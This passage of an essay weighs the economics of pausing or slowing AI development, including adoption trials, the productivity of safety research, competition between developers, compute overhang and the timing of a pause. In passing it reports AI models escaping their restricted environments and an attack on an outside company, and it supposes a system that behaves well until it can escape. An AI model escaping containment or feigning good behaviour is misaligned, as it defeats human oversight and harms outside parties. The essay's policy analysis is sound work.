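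The result holds only if the damages are large. If the harm in a sector is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also think that without regulation companies will adopt too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they propose is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait until it has a better record.

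Their model supports adopting AI over decades, but it gives little support for delaying frontier development by a year or two. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so slower adoption doesn't slow development. The model also counts only output and damage, so it leaves out people who would die waiting for the technology. Society would also learn very little from a short delay, since two years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 18.4%.

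### What people learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the new technology. They think this assumption is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use the technology safely. If people learned only through use, a ban would leave the chance of a disaster at 20% forever.

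A limited trial could then be better than either a ban or full adoption. If a harm would show up as clearly in a tenth of the economy as in all of it, people could learn just as much while exposing far fewer sectors. If learning is proportional to use, however, people would learn slowly, and a 20-year trial would bring the chance down only to 18.4%. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar case for trials. A company can still decline to adopt AI after either running a trial or waiting, but it needs the trial to learn how AI works in its own business.

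Trials suit harms that are limited and visible. Acemoglu and Lensman mention the danger that chatbots will harm pupils' learning and schools will be unable to get rid of them. An education ministry could try the chatbots in fifty schools and compare the results. But no one can test extinction on a small scale, and a system that intended to escape might behave well until it could.

Some dangers also come to light only when developers build and run capable systems. If OpenAI had stopped earlier, for example, nobody would have learned from the attack on Hugging Face. But the victim was an outside company. Such experiments are useful only while developers can keep the damage small, and that gets harder as the systems become more capable.

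### Does waiting make AI safer?

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan instead works backwards from the judgements of the AI Futures Project. The group thinks that going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Strict limits on risk would cut the chance to about 40%.

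Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same reduction. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk, or 64% over a year. In many of the earlier examples, the risk fell by only a tenth each year.

The table applies Gan's formula to other levels of productivity. In every row, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%.

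| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One tenth | 72% |
| Half | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| Double | 17% |

If research achieves nothing, the pause makes matters slightly worse, because the existing models remain in use for another year and one of them might cause the catastrophe. We can't tell from the table which row we are in. The 75% is not a measurement either, and others put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

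The main reason to expect high productivity is that researchers now have better models to study, as Amodei points out. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

AI can also speed up parts of the work. During OpenAI's September pause, agents found flaws in the company's containment for it to repair. Gan used Claude to derive and check equations and to write the simulation code, then checked all the output. But we can't tell from a list of repaired flaws how much the risk of catastrophe fell, since the agents may have missed the flaws that matter most. The same assistance also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and people may not be able to trust a system's work on safety if they don't yet know whether the system is safe.

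Extra computing power may be a poor substitute for time. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and takes about eight months to halve the danger. With 100%, halving the danger still takes 2.9 months. Twenty times the computing power makes the research less than three times as fast because Gan assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns and that half of the normal progress needs no dedicated computing power. Both assumptions are plausible, but Gan has not estimated them from data.

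Because we don't know how productive safety research will be, a regulator can't be sure of controlling both the risk and the length of a delay. A pause of fixed length may end while the risk is still high, whereas a limit on risk keeps it low but may take very long to meet. In Gan's scenario, a risk limit of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies requires safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. This takes at least 17 months of research with all available computing power. If research were a tenth as productive, it would take more than 14 years, and if nobody could meet the limit, the delay would be permanent.

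Gan looks for a plan that keeps the risk under this limit without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months. No plan can do this unless research is at least 57% as productive as the main estimate assumes. If research is at least 69% as productive, the company can do it by spending a year on safety research alone, then resuming development at the original pace with most of its computing power still on safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%.

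But this plan leaves no computing power for customers for 30 months. It would take existing AI away from hospitals and medical researchers, even though continuing to use it is one of the main ways to reduce deaths from a slowdown. If research is as productive as the main estimate assumes, a much milder plan is enough. That plan involves seven and a half months of safety research and loses about 4% of the value of five years of AI services.

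### Can a careful developer afford to wait?

A developer that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By Gan's main estimate, four to eight months of safety research would remove 29% to 50% of later danger. A lead is therefore valuable, but a developer can use it only once and gets no benefit from it if it disappears first.

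In the testing example, suppose a rival might launch during the year. If the rival's system is equally likely to have a 30% or a 2% risk, its launch is worth 84 on average, or 83 after the year's delay. Waiting then makes sense unless the chance of a rival launch is above 80%. If the rival is careless and its system has twice the risk in either case, its launch is worth only 67 after the delay, and waiting makes sense unless the chance of a rival launch is above 19%.

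So competition is a strong reason for a developer to speed up only if its rival is much more careless. Every developer can believe this about the others, and if they all speed up as a result, nobody gains a lead and everyone has less time for safety.

The risk of losing a lead is also a reason to oppose slowdowns that leave out some rivals. If one careful company slows down alone, it uses up its lead, perhaps years before safety research would help most. If all the companies in one country slow down, that country's lead shrinks. A slowdown that also binds foreign rivals uses up no lead. Someone who worries about losing the lead could therefore consistently oppose a slowdown by one company or one country and support an international agreement.

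Bostrom thinks such an agreement may be possible if American and Chinese developers are about level, so that neither could pause alone without falling behind. But he warns that one side might cheat, or that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. An agreement could become harder to reach if one country pulls far ahead and sees no reason to wait for the other. Supporters of a slowdown could reasonably see this as a reason to negotiate soon, though nobody knows how long the opportunity will last.

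### What happens to computing power during a pause?

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause in training frontier models. Bostrom worries that this would build up an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that would make progress explosive once the pause ended. People would then have less time to get used to each new generation of AI. In the extreme case, the pause would last until someone could run a dangerous model on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control.

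In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. If the company uses its usual half of that power for research, the 18 months of development shrink to about 11. A 12-month pause therefore delays the most advanced AI by only about five months.

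An overhang thus makes a pause less effective, but it also reduces the deaths the pause causes, because medicine gets the new systems sooner. If development catches up after a one-year pause, neither critics can count a full year of deaths nor supporters a full year of delay, although researchers would still have had the twelve months to work on safety.

Whether the extra computing power is dangerous depends on how companies use it. A company that resumes after a one-year pause could follow its original schedule by spending an eighth of its computing power on research instead of half. It could use the rest for safety work, as in Gan's plan. This would require a rule on how companies use their computing power after the pause, since a company racing to catch up would be unlikely to hold back by choice.

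### Pause now, or save the pause for later?

People may tire of an early pause and then refuse a later one that would help more. Bostrom also warns that those who call for a pause may lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. Their campaign could even convince governments that AI is strategically important, which would intensify the race to develop it.

These worries are reasonable, but recent history counts against the one about credibility. The 2023 calls for a pause went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Bostrom himself notes that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

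We can estimate how much an early pause could reduce the chance of a late one and still be worthwhile. In an earlier example, a year's pause cut the risk by a tenth if it came before AGI existed and by half if it came afterwards. From a starting point of 20%, the risk falls to 18% with the early pause alone, 10% with the late pause alone, and 9% with both. If the late pause would otherwise be certain, the early one is worthwhile only if it has less than an 11% chance of preventing the late one. But if the late pause would otherwise have only a 50% chance of happening, the early one would lower the risk even if it reduced that chance to 35%.

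Saving political will for later makes sense only if people can be fairly confident that a later pause will happen. That is doubtful, because the final stage may be very short. In Gan's scenario, AI makes the second half of its progress in the last three of its 18 months. A legislature that waited for that stage to begin and then took six months to pass a law would be too late.

A late pause could also be dangerous in itself. Under Gan's formulas, with safety research at its usual level, a one-month pause at the start of the period removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. A pause at month 15 removes less than twice as much as it adds. A pause with one month to go adds about three times as much as it removes, because the models already in use are so dangerous by then.

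This seems to contradict Bostrom's finding that a pause is most useful once AGI exists. But Bostrom imagines that developers hold back a finished system and study it, while in Gan's scenario the latest models are already out in the world. When a pause is most useful therefore depends largely on whether a company can contain such a system. OpenAI's models got out of their restricted environments more than once in 2026, which is a reason not to rely on a late pause alone.

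Instead of pausing now, governments could pass a law that requires a pause only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Frontier development could continue until that point, so any medical benefits from it would not be delayed. Meanwhile, inspectors could practise on current models, and companies would know the conditions in advance. Choosing a trigger that comes early enough would be difficult, because a model may become dangerous before anyone has tested it.
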